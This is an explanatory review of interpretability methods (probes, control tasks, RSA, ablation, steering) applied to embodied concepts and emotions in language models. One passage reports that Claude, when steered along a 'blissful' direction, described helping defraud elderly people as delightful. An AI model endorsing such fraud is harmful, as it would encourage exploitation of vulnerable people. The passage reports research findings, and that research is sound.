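# How language models represent force, emotion and other embodied concepts

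## Embodied concepts and the inside of a language model

An embodied concept is one that people seem to learn or understand partly through bodily sensation, movement or feeling. Standard examples are push, balance, pressure, pain and fear. A language model has no body. Its training adjusts billions of numbers to make it better at predicting the next piece of a text, and what it learns from text about pressure or pain comes from the way people write. Researchers have begun to look for counterparts of these concepts in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence.

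English speakers naturally use the same word in "pressure on the valve", "pressure on the minister" and "I feel under pressure". In the first, a fluid pushes against metal. The second need not involve physical contact, and the third reports a feeling, perhaps with a tight chest. The three uses also share vocabulary: each kind of pressure can build, mount, ease or become too much to withstand. A model trained on text can learn from that vocabulary, so it might connect the phrases by little more than their shared spelling, or by the words that tend to appear together. It might also represent a more abstract pattern, in which one thing pushes, another resists, and the thing resisting may give way. The model's answers alone will often fit any of these possibilities, which is the main reason for looking inside it.

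### Image schemas

Cognitive linguists have a developed account of what the body contributes to such a word. Evans and Green (2006), in *Embodiment and conceptual structure*, a textbook chapter, state its central thesis: the kind of body people have determines and limits the concepts they can form. The account's main device is the image schema, a recurrent pattern of bodily experience, such as BALANCE or RESISTANCE, which on this theory structures both physical and abstract thought. (Linguists write the names of schemas in capitals.)

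Dodge and Lakoff (2005), in *On the neural basis of image schemas*, trace the idea to the mid-1970s. The linguists Leonard Talmy and Ronald Langacker had independently found that languages differ widely in their spatial words but build them from a small set of schemas, including paths, contact and various forces. In 1987 the philosopher Mark Johnson, a close collaborator of the linguist George Lakoff, proposed that the schemas come from everyday bodily experience. He defined a schema as a structure that recurs across many different experiences, has few parts and supports inferences. The word "image" is slightly misleading because, as Evans and Green point out, it covers touch and the sense of balance as well as sight.

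BALANCE shows how the account is supposed to work. Gibbs and Colston (1995), in *The cognitive psychological reality of image schemas and their transformations*, start with a baby who stands, wobbles and drops to the floor, and a boy who struggles to stay up on a bicycle. They add less obvious cases in which the body departs from an equilibrium and returns to it, such as warming cold hands or emptying a full bladder. All these cases share a point or axis with forces or weights arranged around it so that they counteract each other. This simple structure lets people infer that adding weight to one side will tip the thing unless something on the other side makes up for it. People reason in the same way about the balance of power between states or a balanced view of a dispute. The theory holds that these domains share a word because they share this structure. SUPPORT works the same way in an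 example from *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (Wicke and Wachowiak, 2024). Children see tables and chairs hold things up, and adults speak of supporting a friend.

An account like this can easily become circular if linguists infer schemas from expressions and then use those schemas to explain the same expressions. Gibbs and Colston describe a set of experiments on the verb "stand" designed to avoid this by measuring bodily experience first. Volunteers stood up, bent over and stretched onto tiptoe, then rated how closely each of twelve schemas related to their experience of standing. BALANCE, VERTICALITY, CENTER-PERIPHERY, RESISTANCE and LINKAGE were rated highest. In a second experiment, participants sorted 35 senses of "stand" by similarity of meaning, and in a third, they rated 32 senses against the five schemas. Those ratings predicted 79% of the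 groupings. For example, "don't stand for such treatment" and "stand against great odds" had the same profile, with RESISTANCE first.

This is decent evidence that people recognise a connection between bodily patterns and abstract meanings, though Gibbs and Colston do not claim that people call up a schema each time they hear the word. A further complication for the study of language models is that the participants judged schemas from verbal descriptions. If the link between "stand" and RESISTANCE is regular enough for people to report in words, it may also be regular enough to leave traces in what they write, and a model could then learn it without any bodily experience of standing.

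### Four kinds of target

A researcher looking for "pressure" inside a model has to choose among at least four parts of the concept, which require different comparisons.

| Target | In the case of "pressure" | What researchers can compare a model with |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily experience attached to a word | How strongly the word relates to touch, muscular effort or a tight chest | Human norms: average ratings of words by many people |
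| Affect (emotion and feeling) | How unpleasant and how intense it is to feel under pressure | Emotion labels; ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity) |
| Patterns of force | Who pushes, who resists, who gives way | Labels that linguists assign on the basis of a theory |
| Physical quantities | How large the force on the valve is | Values from equations or simulated physics |

These do not always occur together. The valve is under pressure but feels nothing. Fear involves affect and bodily symptoms, but no obvious pair of opposed forces. Evans and Green note that psychologists contrast sensory experience, from which image schemas derive, with introspective experience such as emotion, so a finding about fear does not necessarily apply to image schemas. Some cases fit more than one category. One of Johnson's own illustrations of force, quoted by Evans and Green, is the feeling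 of food pressing outwards on an overfull stomach, which is also an example of interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state.

Force also needs to be separated from space, because the two usually appear in the same sentence. Talmy's analysis of force dynamics covers how language describes one entity acting on, resisting, blocking or letting another. Dodge and Lakoff list force dynamics as largely independent of the other spatial distinctions that languages draw, and as reflecting senses other than sight. Leto, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, make a similar distinction for practical purposes. They had a language model sort metaphorical verbs into groups for spatial motion, force, balance and everything else. "Burden", as in taxes that burden the middle class, goes under force, since a load and its bearer push against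 each other.

Research has covered the four targets unevenly. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) say that models presumably also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort. They chose emotion because AI assistants express enthusiasm or concern all the time but rarely express bodily states outside roleplay. That is a sensible reason for a study of how assistants behave, but the study leaves aside the more literally bodily concepts.

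### No map to compare with

Spatial concepts have a large advantage for this research because a model's representation of a place can be compared with its true coordinates, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and trained a probe, a simple predictor, to read latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probe's predictions on places it had not seen accounted for about 91% of the variation in the true coordinates (an R² of 0.911). For addresses and landmarks within New York City, R² fell to 0.359.

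A probe could predict latitude well even if the model stored only which country each place is in, because the probe could assign each country its typical latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute place, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a learned spatial feature. They could run this check because the missing country's true location is known.

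Researchers cannot look up the position of fear or resistance, so they use substitutes, each with a weakness. The most common substitute is human ratings, which vary with how they are collected. Wicke and Wachowiak asked several models the "stand" questions and compared the models' answers, not their activations, with the human averages. For BALANCE in "the clock stands on the mantle", people averaged 4.46 on a seven-point scale and GPT-4 answered 1. When the prompt also included "stand in awe" for comparison, GPT-4 answered 4. The human averages came from 27 students who rated the whole list of phrases one after another. A mismatch between a model's answers and human ratings can therefore reflect the rating procedure as much as the concept.

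Labels from theory carry a different risk, because the theory might be wrong or incomplete. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats a concept as a space of possible values, such as a line for time or a plane or sphere for places. Emotion fits this scheme only if someone supplies a mathematical model of it, such as one that places every emotion by valence, arousal and dominance (roughly, the sense of being in control). A researcher who then finds those axes in a language model has found agreement with that theory of emotion. Simulated physics avoids this problem and gives exact values for the valve, but it can't provide labels for the minister.

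There may also be no map inside the model. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave eleven models short prompts about family trees, age comparisons and similar relations, then altered the models' internal states to learn how the models stored what they had read. The models mostly kept separate pairwise links and combined them when a question required it, with little sign of a global coordinate system. The study tested relations introduced in a prompt, not concepts learned during training. Still, pushing and blocking are also relations between two parties, and researchers who expect a neat space of forces could miss them.

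### How a transformer turns text into activations

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a starting vector, a list of numbers learned for that token in training. The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a part usually called an MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

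How the layers pass on their results matters most for the search. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream at each position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Most studies use "activation" to mean a snapshot of this vector at one layer and one word position. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

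Attention draws only on the current and earlier words, so it matters where in the text a researcher records the activations. If the whole text is "pressure on the valve" or "pressure on the minister", the activations at "pressure" are identical. They differ only at "valve" and "minister", so a comparison of the phrases has to use the last word or an average over several positions, including the last.

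The single numbers in an activation usually mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, and the model's weights with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept is said to vary. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that these were the values at the last word of each phrase:

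| Phrase | Activation | Amount along p | Amount along q |
|---|---|---|---|
| pressure on the valve | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| pressure on the minister | (5, 2.5) | 5 | 2.5 |
| I feel under pressure | (−1, 7) | 5 | −5 |

Here p is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and q is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it. The amount along p is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so for the valve it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. All three phrases have the same value along p, though neither column of raw numbers shows anything in common between them. They differ only along q, which in this invented case separates public dealings from private feeling.

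All three phrases contain the word "pressure", and attention can carry a trace of that word forward, so p might be only that trace rather than a representation of one thing pushing against another. A fairer test would include "the lobbyists leaned on the minister", which describes a push without using the word, and "blood pressure monitor", where the word appears but hardly suggests a push.

In a real model, researchers first have to find p. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for emotions by averaging activations over many short stories about each emotion and subtracting the average across all emotions. This works to the extent that a model represents several things at once by adding their vectors together, an idea known as superposition. Modell describes the simple version, in which each concept is either present or absent and has its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Continuous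 concepts can need more than one direction. In Llama-2, for example, the release dates of songs, films and books lie along a curve through several dimensions.

Qin and colleagues offer some direct evidence for this addition. In their family-tree prompts, the activation at a name was roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for that person's role. They used one name to calculate the difference between two role vectors. When they applied that difference to other names, the model answered as though those people had swapped places in the family.

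Averaging finds only directions for which a researcher already has labelled texts, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without labels. This second, smaller network learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activation accurately and for using few entries at a time. In the two-number example, the dictionary might have three entries, p, q and the reverse of q, none of which can appear in a negative amount. "Pressure on the valve" is then 5 of p, and "I feel under pressure" is 5 of p plus 5 of reversed q. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is most active and try to name it. *Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the method to emotion in a small open model,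 on the grounds that directions found one emotion at a time may not generalise to others.

The term "feature" can mean any internal variable of a model that responds to an interpretable property, such as an SAE entry or a single direction that a researcher found by averaging. Two papers that both report a "fear feature" may therefore have found rather different objects.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, or by fixing a feature at a chosen value, and then see how the output changes. For example, an unrelated phrase might have the activation (4, −3), which has no component along p. Adding twice p gives (5.2, −1.4), which has 2 along p and the same amount along q as before. If p stands for pushing, the model's continuation should shift towards strain or resistance. Modell did something equivalent with release dates,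 and could change the year Llama-2 gave when completing a sentence about a song or a film by adding vectors that follow the curve for time. Gurnee and Tegmark state that a successful probe cannot show that a model uses a direction, because the model may carry information that it never uses.

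## What counts as evidence that a model represents a concept

The claim that a model represents pressure can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a probe can detect from the activations alone whether a text involves pressure. A stronger claim is that the activations share the structure of the concept, so that similar cases of pressure have similar activations, and the activations shift consistently when the push grows or the thing resisting it gives way. The strongest is that the model uses this information, so that changing it would change what the model writes. The word "encodes" can describe all three, which makes them easy to confuse.

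### Decoding

The standard decoder is a linear probe. For an activation h, it calculates

probabilities = softmax(A·h + b)

where A holds a row of weights for each label, b holds a constant for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, such as "force" and "no force", this amounts to one direction and a cut-off point along it. To predict a rating, such as how strongly a word relates to touch, the probe outputs a single number instead. In both cases the researcher trains only the probe, leaves the language model unchanged and measures success on new examples.

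The difference of means is a cruder method that requires no training:

direction v = (average h over texts about the concept) − (average h over comparison texts)

projection score = (h·v) / (length of v)

Suppose the activations average (4, 3) for texts about resistance and (1, −1) for comparison texts. The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5. A new text with the activation (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts, whether or not it relates to resistance.

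If a probe does no better than chance on new examples, that is evidence against decodability only for that kind of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could judge the physical plausibility of events from the activations of video models, using pairs of similar clips that required opposite answers. For a model called V-JEPA, a linear probe got both clips right in 47.5% of pairs, while a more flexible probe that could use information across time in the clip got both right in 95.0%. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the information was largely missing.

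Flexible probes carry the opposite risk, because they can learn the task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from this. A control task keeps the same inputs and the same set of labels but gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. If the labels are parts of speech, "push" might count as an adjective in every sentence. The only way to do well is to recognise each word and memorise its label. Their measure is

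selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, which used random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. When they shrank the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real task barely changed. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective, at 31.4 points.

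An example with invented figures shows how this could go wrong for an embodied concept. A researcher collects 50 sentences for each of 40 verbs. Half the verbs, including "push", "press" and "resist", have the label "force", and the rest, including "glow", "own" and "hum", have the label "no force". She trains a linear probe on 40 sentences per verb and tests it on the other ten. She then randomly reassigns the two labels among the verbs and trains an identical probe on the new labels. Finally, she returns to the real labels but leaves every sentence for ten of the verbs out of training.

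| Test (invented figures) | Sentences right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels, new sentences with familiar verbs | 384 of 400 | 96% |
| Random labels, new sentences with familiar verbs | 372 of 400 | 93% |
| Real labels, verbs absent from training | 305 of 500 | 61% |

Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones, is only 3 points. The probe could therefore have reached 96% by identifying which of the 40 verbs it was given and applying a memorized label. Even a linear probe can do this, because a flat boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions can divide 40 clusters in almost any way. Studies of embodied concepts often face this problem because they have to use short word lists. The 96% is no evidence that the model represents force, though it doesn't prove that the model lacks such a representation. The 61% accuracy on verbs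 the probe wasn't trained on is more informative, but it is weak evidence because chance is 50% and, with only ten verbs, the difference could easily be luck.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Its trained prompt, used in place of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. That score would suggest an unselective probe, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A model that keeps the identity of each word easy to read will make a control task easier for any probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring, roughly, how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a great deal of data or a complicated rule scores worse on this measure, even if its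 final accuracy is high.

### Confounds of embodied concepts

A selective probe may still detect the wrong property. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, notes that parts of speech correlate with word frequency, so a probe for parts of speech might instead detect how common a word is. Embodied concepts are particularly prone to this problem because bodily words differ from other words in several ways.

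| Confound | How it can pass for the concept | A fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The concept word | "Pressure" appears in most texts about pressure, so a probe may detect only the word | Texts that describe a push without the word, and texts that use the word in another sense |
| Word frequency | "Push" is much more common than "exert" | Word lists matched for frequency |
| Concreteness | Words for touch often name things that people can also see and handle | Concrete words with little connection to touch, such as "rainbow" |
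| Sentiment | Pain, fear and pressure are mostly unpleasant | Unpleasant matters that are not bodily, such as bankruptcy, and pleasant ones that are, such as a massage |
| Topic | Texts about balance may all concern gymnastics or accounts | The same topics for every concept, with some kept for testing |

Researchers can also design a control task around one suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label but removed any others. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed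 this control. A study of pain could control for sentiment in the same way, by grouping equally unpleasant words and shuffling the labels within each group. If the real probe did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, sentiment would be enough to explain its success.

Removing one confound can strengthen another. When Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about each emotion, they used the same 100 topics throughout and banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Their instructions asked for body language and physical sensations instead, and nervous characters in the published examples have sweaty palms, tight throats and hammering hearts. A direction averaged over such stories could partly represent bodily symptoms rather than the emotion. One of their later tests helps with this problem. They changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, in a message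 from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The "terrified" direction became more active in later layers at the dangerous dose, although the message describes no fear or physical symptoms of fear.

### Structure

A probe could identify "push", "shove", "fear" and "float" perfectly even if the model placed the four words at random, because it only needs them to be distinguishable. Representational similarity analysis, usually shortened to RSA, tests the arrangement. The researcher obtains a vector for each concept and calculates how similar every pair is, typically by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. She then does the same with an outside standard such as human norms, and correlates the two lists:

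RSA score = correlation, over all pairs i and j, between M(i, j) and H(i, j)

where M(i, j) is the similarity of concepts i and j in the model and H(i, j) is their similarity according to people. If people judge "push" and "shove" to be close and both to be far from "float", the model's vectors should follow the same pattern.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how similar concepts are to one another in the model with how similar they are in human ratings. It therefore works even if the model has thousands of dimensions and the set of norms only six, and even though the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. For the same reason, RSA can compare one layer with another. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the similarities among their emotion directions at each of 14 layers and found much the same pattern from the early-middle layers onwards.

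A high RSA score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pairs it compares are not independent. The 171 emotions studied by Sofroniew and colleagues form 14,535 pairs, but each emotion appears in 170 of them. Researchers usually account for this by shuffling the names of the concepts many times and checking how often the shuffled scores are as high as the real one. The claim of structure fails if the real score is no better than the shuffled ones. It is also in doubt if something simpler explains the score. Fear and pain are both unpleasant and joy is not, so a model that stored only pleasantness would already match human judgements of emotion fairly well. The structure might also come from vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple model of word meaning, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show a similar arrangement.

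A test for the concept of force should probably examine roles rather than similarity between words, because force depends on what pushes and what is pushed. "The flood pushed against the wall" and "the wall pushed against the flood" contain the same words but reverse those roles. A model that represents the structure of force should treat that reversal consistently across many pairs, including pairs about social pressure between ministers and lobbyists. If a researcher could tell from the activations only that both sentences involved pushing, she would have evidence that the model represents the topic, but no evidence that it represents the roles.

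### Use

RSA, like a probe, leaves the model as it is, so to test for use researchers have to change something inside it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, define the causal effect of an internal component as

effect = F(component replaced) − F(component as it was)

where F is a number taken from the output, such as the model's score for a particular next word. Their survey treats this as the usual follow-up to a probe. The replacement can be the matching value from a different text, which researchers call patching. It can also be zero, which they call ablation. Steering adds to the value instead.

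Ablating a direction w of length 1 means subtracting however much of it the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

In the earlier two-number example, the activation for "pressure on the minister" was (5, 2.5), with 5 along the direction p = (0.6, 0.8). Ablating p removes that part and leaves (2, −1.5), which has the same amount along q as before. If the model wrote about ministers giving way under pressure before the ablation and writes about something else after it, it seems to have needed p. If its output doesn't change, it seems not to have needed p.

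Both conclusions are premature, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang ablated the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In every case tested, the new probe recovered the original accuracy. The information had been present in more than one form, and ablation had removed only the form the first probe read.

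For example, suppose a model stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y). If later layers read the first copy, the model's performance collapses even though the second copy remains. If they read the second, performance stays the same even though the model depends completely on the value.

Jiang's alternative, based on earlier work, is to remove a direction, train another probe, remove its direction too and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. This must damage the model more than removing an equal number of random directions does. In two small pretrained language models that Jiang had fine-tuned on the tasks, the deletion reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions. Some of the representations had looked irrelevant under single-direction ablation. The procedure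 removes only what a linear probe can read, so a model could still hold the quantity in another form.

Steering a model with a large enough push in any direction can take its activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe helping someone defraud elderly people, while adding a "blissful" direction at the words for the activity. At 0.3 times the typical size of an activation, the model called the fraud delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, it was cheerful in a general way and no longer mentioned fraud. The weaker push changed the model's attitude to the activity, but the stronger one seems to have interfered with its reading of the question.

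Even a moderate push shows only that a direction can influence the output. The model may not normally rely on it, and a "fear" direction may do little more than make words such as "terror" more likely. Jiang also cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit produced the expected output by activating an otherwise dormant pathway. Good steering experiments therefore try several strengths, compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, and look at behaviour that doesn't involve naming the concept.

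The place where researchers can best read a concept may not be where the model uses it. For the "blissful" and "hostile" directions, Sofroniew and colleagues found that activity correlated with Claude's preferences between tasks about equally well at every layer they examined, but steering changed those preferences strongly only in the middle layers. Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the SAE features a probe relied on most seemed to have little influence on whether the model answered "true" or "false".

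A model can also use information that a probe fails to find, so a failed probe does not rule out use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Probes could recover little about the count from activations at certain image positions in the middle layers, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same positions, but replacing the activations there had no effect.

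### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to whatever emotion matters at that point in the text. If an angry man discusses the weather, the "angry" direction may be only weakly active. The researchers also looked for a lasting record of a character's mood, present at every word he says whether or not it shows. The search failed despite high initial probe scores.

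The researchers generated dialogues between two named characters, each with a preamble describing how one of them really felt. The dialogues covered 15 emotions and five kinds of scenario. Using data from all five, the researchers trained a logistic regression (a linear probe of the kind described above) to classify that character's emotion from the activations recorded while the character was speaking. They tested it on the held-out 10% of the data, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

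| Scenario | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| The character hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| The character talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The character writes a story about someone with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| The character discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

The probe did far better than chance even when the character was hiding the emotion, which would count as success if decodability were the only test. Sofroniew and colleagues then ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents and found little discernible emotion in the passages that produced the strongest responses. The responses were also very weak throughout. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training data.

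The published prompts suggest what some of those quirks were. Every preamble states the character's real emotion, so attention could carry a trace of the word "angry" into the dialogue without the model maintaining any record of a mood. In the neutral-topic scenario, the researchers generated only the preamble and attached it to a dialogue unrelated to the emotion, and accuracy was much lower than in any other scenario. In the others, a model wrote the character's lines after being told the emotion, so the wording may well have contained small cues. The probe also did better on hidden emotions than on open ones, which is odd. The test examples came from the same prompts as the training examples, so they shared these cues and could not expose the problem.

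The failure is evidence against an always-present signal that a linear probe could read from these activations. Claude may still track a character's mood in some other way. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the record could be nonlinear, or that the model could store it at earlier words and retrieve it through attention when the mood becomes relevant.

### A quantity that is encoded but not used

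In the Claude study, the probe had probably learned something other than a lasting emotion. A probe can also read the right quantity from a network that doesn't use it. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) reports such a case with energy, in networks that predict physical systems rather than text.

Their main example is a small network that receives the state of a swinging pendulum and predicts its state a moment later. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00. To find out whether the network used it, Liao and Cao took the activation h for one state and replaced its component along the energy direction u (a vector of length 1) with the component from another state, the donor:

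h′ = h + u(u·h_donor − u·h)

They then let the network finish its prediction. If the network relied on energy, donors with more energy should have pushed the prediction one way and donors with less should have pushed it the other way. They tested this by calculating τ, the correlation between the change in the prediction and the difference in energy. τ was −0.01, and the edit had less effect than one along a random direction.

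A frictionless pendulum's angle and speed determine both its energy and its next position. A network that has the angle and speed can predict the next position without working out the energy. Its hidden layer will still contain many functions of those two numbers, and a probe can probably recover the energy from a weighted sum of them.

Liao and Cao also trained a new output stage on the same frozen activations to give the pendulum's turning point, which depends on its energy. The same edit moved this output as expected, with a τ of 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a quantity, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The original network never changed, and an output stage trained to give something equivalent to energy would almost have to use energy. The result does show that the edit was large enough to affect a component that depends on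 energy, which makes the null result for the original network more credible.

The pattern also appeared in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow trained by another group. Kinetic energy could be decoded from its activations with an R² of 0.92, but swapping the value barely affected the model's predictions (τ = 0.06). Whether a model uses a quantity it encodes seems to matter in practice. Liao and Cao compared twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly in all twelve, but six failed badly once the shortcut stopped working, with an accuracy of 0.14 against 1.00 for the others. The editing test did distinguish the two groups.

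Overwriting one direction leaves any other copies of the quantity in place, which is the problem Jiang identified. Liao and Cao acknowledge that their method can therefore underestimate how much a model uses a quantity, though they report that energy stayed inert even when they edited up to 16 directions at once. They also report a τ of −1.02 for one test on momentum, which is impossible for a correlation, so some of the secondary figures may need checking.

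None of the systems tested is a language model. A network can predict a pendulum's next position without calculating its energy, but the likely next word after "the pressure kept rising until the pipe" depends on what pressure does to pipes. Such physical information is therefore more useful for predicting text than for predicting the pendulum, but a language model could also continue the sentence correctly because "pipe" and "burst" often appear together.

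## Touch, movement and inner sensation in word meanings

Researchers usually compare models with people on the bodily side of word meaning using a very large set of ratings, *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019). For these norms, 3,500 English speakers rated how strongly they experience 39,707 words and two-word phrases through six senses and five parts of the body. The senses are touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception, which the questionnaire described as "sensations inside your body". The parts of the body are the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, and the torso.

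### What the Lancaster norms measure

Raters saw one word at a time. For the senses, they rated to what extent they experience the word through each sense, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). For the parts of the body, they rated to what extent they experience the word by performing an action with the hand, the foot and so on. On average, about 18 people rated each word on the senses and 19 on the actions. Averaging their answers gives each word a profile of eleven numbers.

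Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used the same eleven scales for Mandarin and published two complete profiles:

| Dimension | "Longing" | "Breakfast" |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1.45 | 3.60 |
| Hearing | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| Taste | 0.55 | 4.50 |
| Smell | 0.50 | 3.90 |
| Touch | 1.05 | 2.70 |
| Interoception | 4.15 | 2.95 |
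| Foot and leg | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Hand and arm | 0.85 | 2.65 |
| Mouth and throat | 1.05 | 3.80 |
| Head | 0.65 | 2.15 |
| Torso | 0.65 | 1.45 |

"Longing" is rated far higher for interoception than for anything else. "Breakfast" is rated high for taste, smell, vision and use of the mouth.

In the English norms, vision has the highest of the eleven ratings for 57% of the nearly 40,000 words. Touch has the highest rating for only 649 words and interoception for 1,766, so a random sample of the vocabulary will contain few words of either kind.

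A rating measures how strong an association is, but not what the association is. Interoception is the strongest sense for both "ulcer" and "empathy", although an ulcer is a sore and empathy is a response to someone else's feelings. A touch rating for "pressure" could not show which thing pushes, which resists, or whether the push hurts. A model could reproduce all eleven ratings for every word and still have no representation of what pressure feels like or how it works.

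The norms also give each word only one profile, even if it has several meanings. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected new ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences. "Market" was rated lower on almost every dimension in "stock market" and "housing market" than on its own, but higher for smell in "fish market". On one dimension, rated from 0 to 5, "jam" in "It was a traffic jam" differed by 4.25 points from "jam" alone. Ratings of isolated words tended to be closer to those for the word's more dominant meaning. A single profile for "pressure" probably has the same bias, so it would be a poor standard for judging how a model represents both pressure on a valve and pressure on a minister.

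### Predicting the ratings from text

If the way people write about things reflects how they experience them, the ratings should be partly predictable from text alone. The simplest test uses word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per word, learned from the contexts in which each word appears. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) took embeddings for 34,110 entries in the Lancaster norms and trained a small neural network to predict the eleven ratings. They held out 15% of the entries for testing, so the network could not succeed by memorising each word's ratings, although closely related forms of a word may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

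Gupta and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Guessing the average profile for every word gave a mean squared error of 0.028, and the network reduced this to 0.016 or 0.017, depending on the type of embedding. On the original five-point scale, the typical error fell from about 0.8 points to 0.6. Embeddings clearly contain some of the information in the ratings, but the predictions are far from exact.

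A second method did slightly better with Word2Vec embeddings, with an error of 0.015. It predicts a word's rating by averaging the known ratings of the five words with the most similar embeddings. This works even if no direction in the embedding space represents touch. If "thorny" has an embedding close to that of "prickly", its predicted touch rating will be roughly right, and so will its other predicted ratings, for the same reason. Success at predicting the norms therefore shows that words with similar bodily associations appear in similar contexts, but not that the vectors represent touch separately from everything else these words have in common.

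Taste and smell had the lowest errors of all the senses. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that text captures them well, but a likelier explanation is that most words have little to do with taste or smell. In the Lancaster norms, the average taste rating is 0.32, and taste and smell ratings vary less from word to word than those for any other sense, so a guess close to zero is usually right.

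Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in Mandarin, using a linear probe and 2,859 words, and measured how well the predictions ranked unseen words. By this measure, taste came last, with a rank correlation of 0.39, and vision came first, with 0.78; the average over the eleven dimensions was 0.62. For "longing", the probe predicted an interoception rating of 3.61, against the actual 4.15. For "breakfast", it predicted a taste rating of only 3.04, against 4.50. The probe also recovered part of the overall arrangement of the words, with a representational similarity (RSA) score of 0.54. They chose fixed embeddings partly because large language models may have been trained on images or on text containing published norms.

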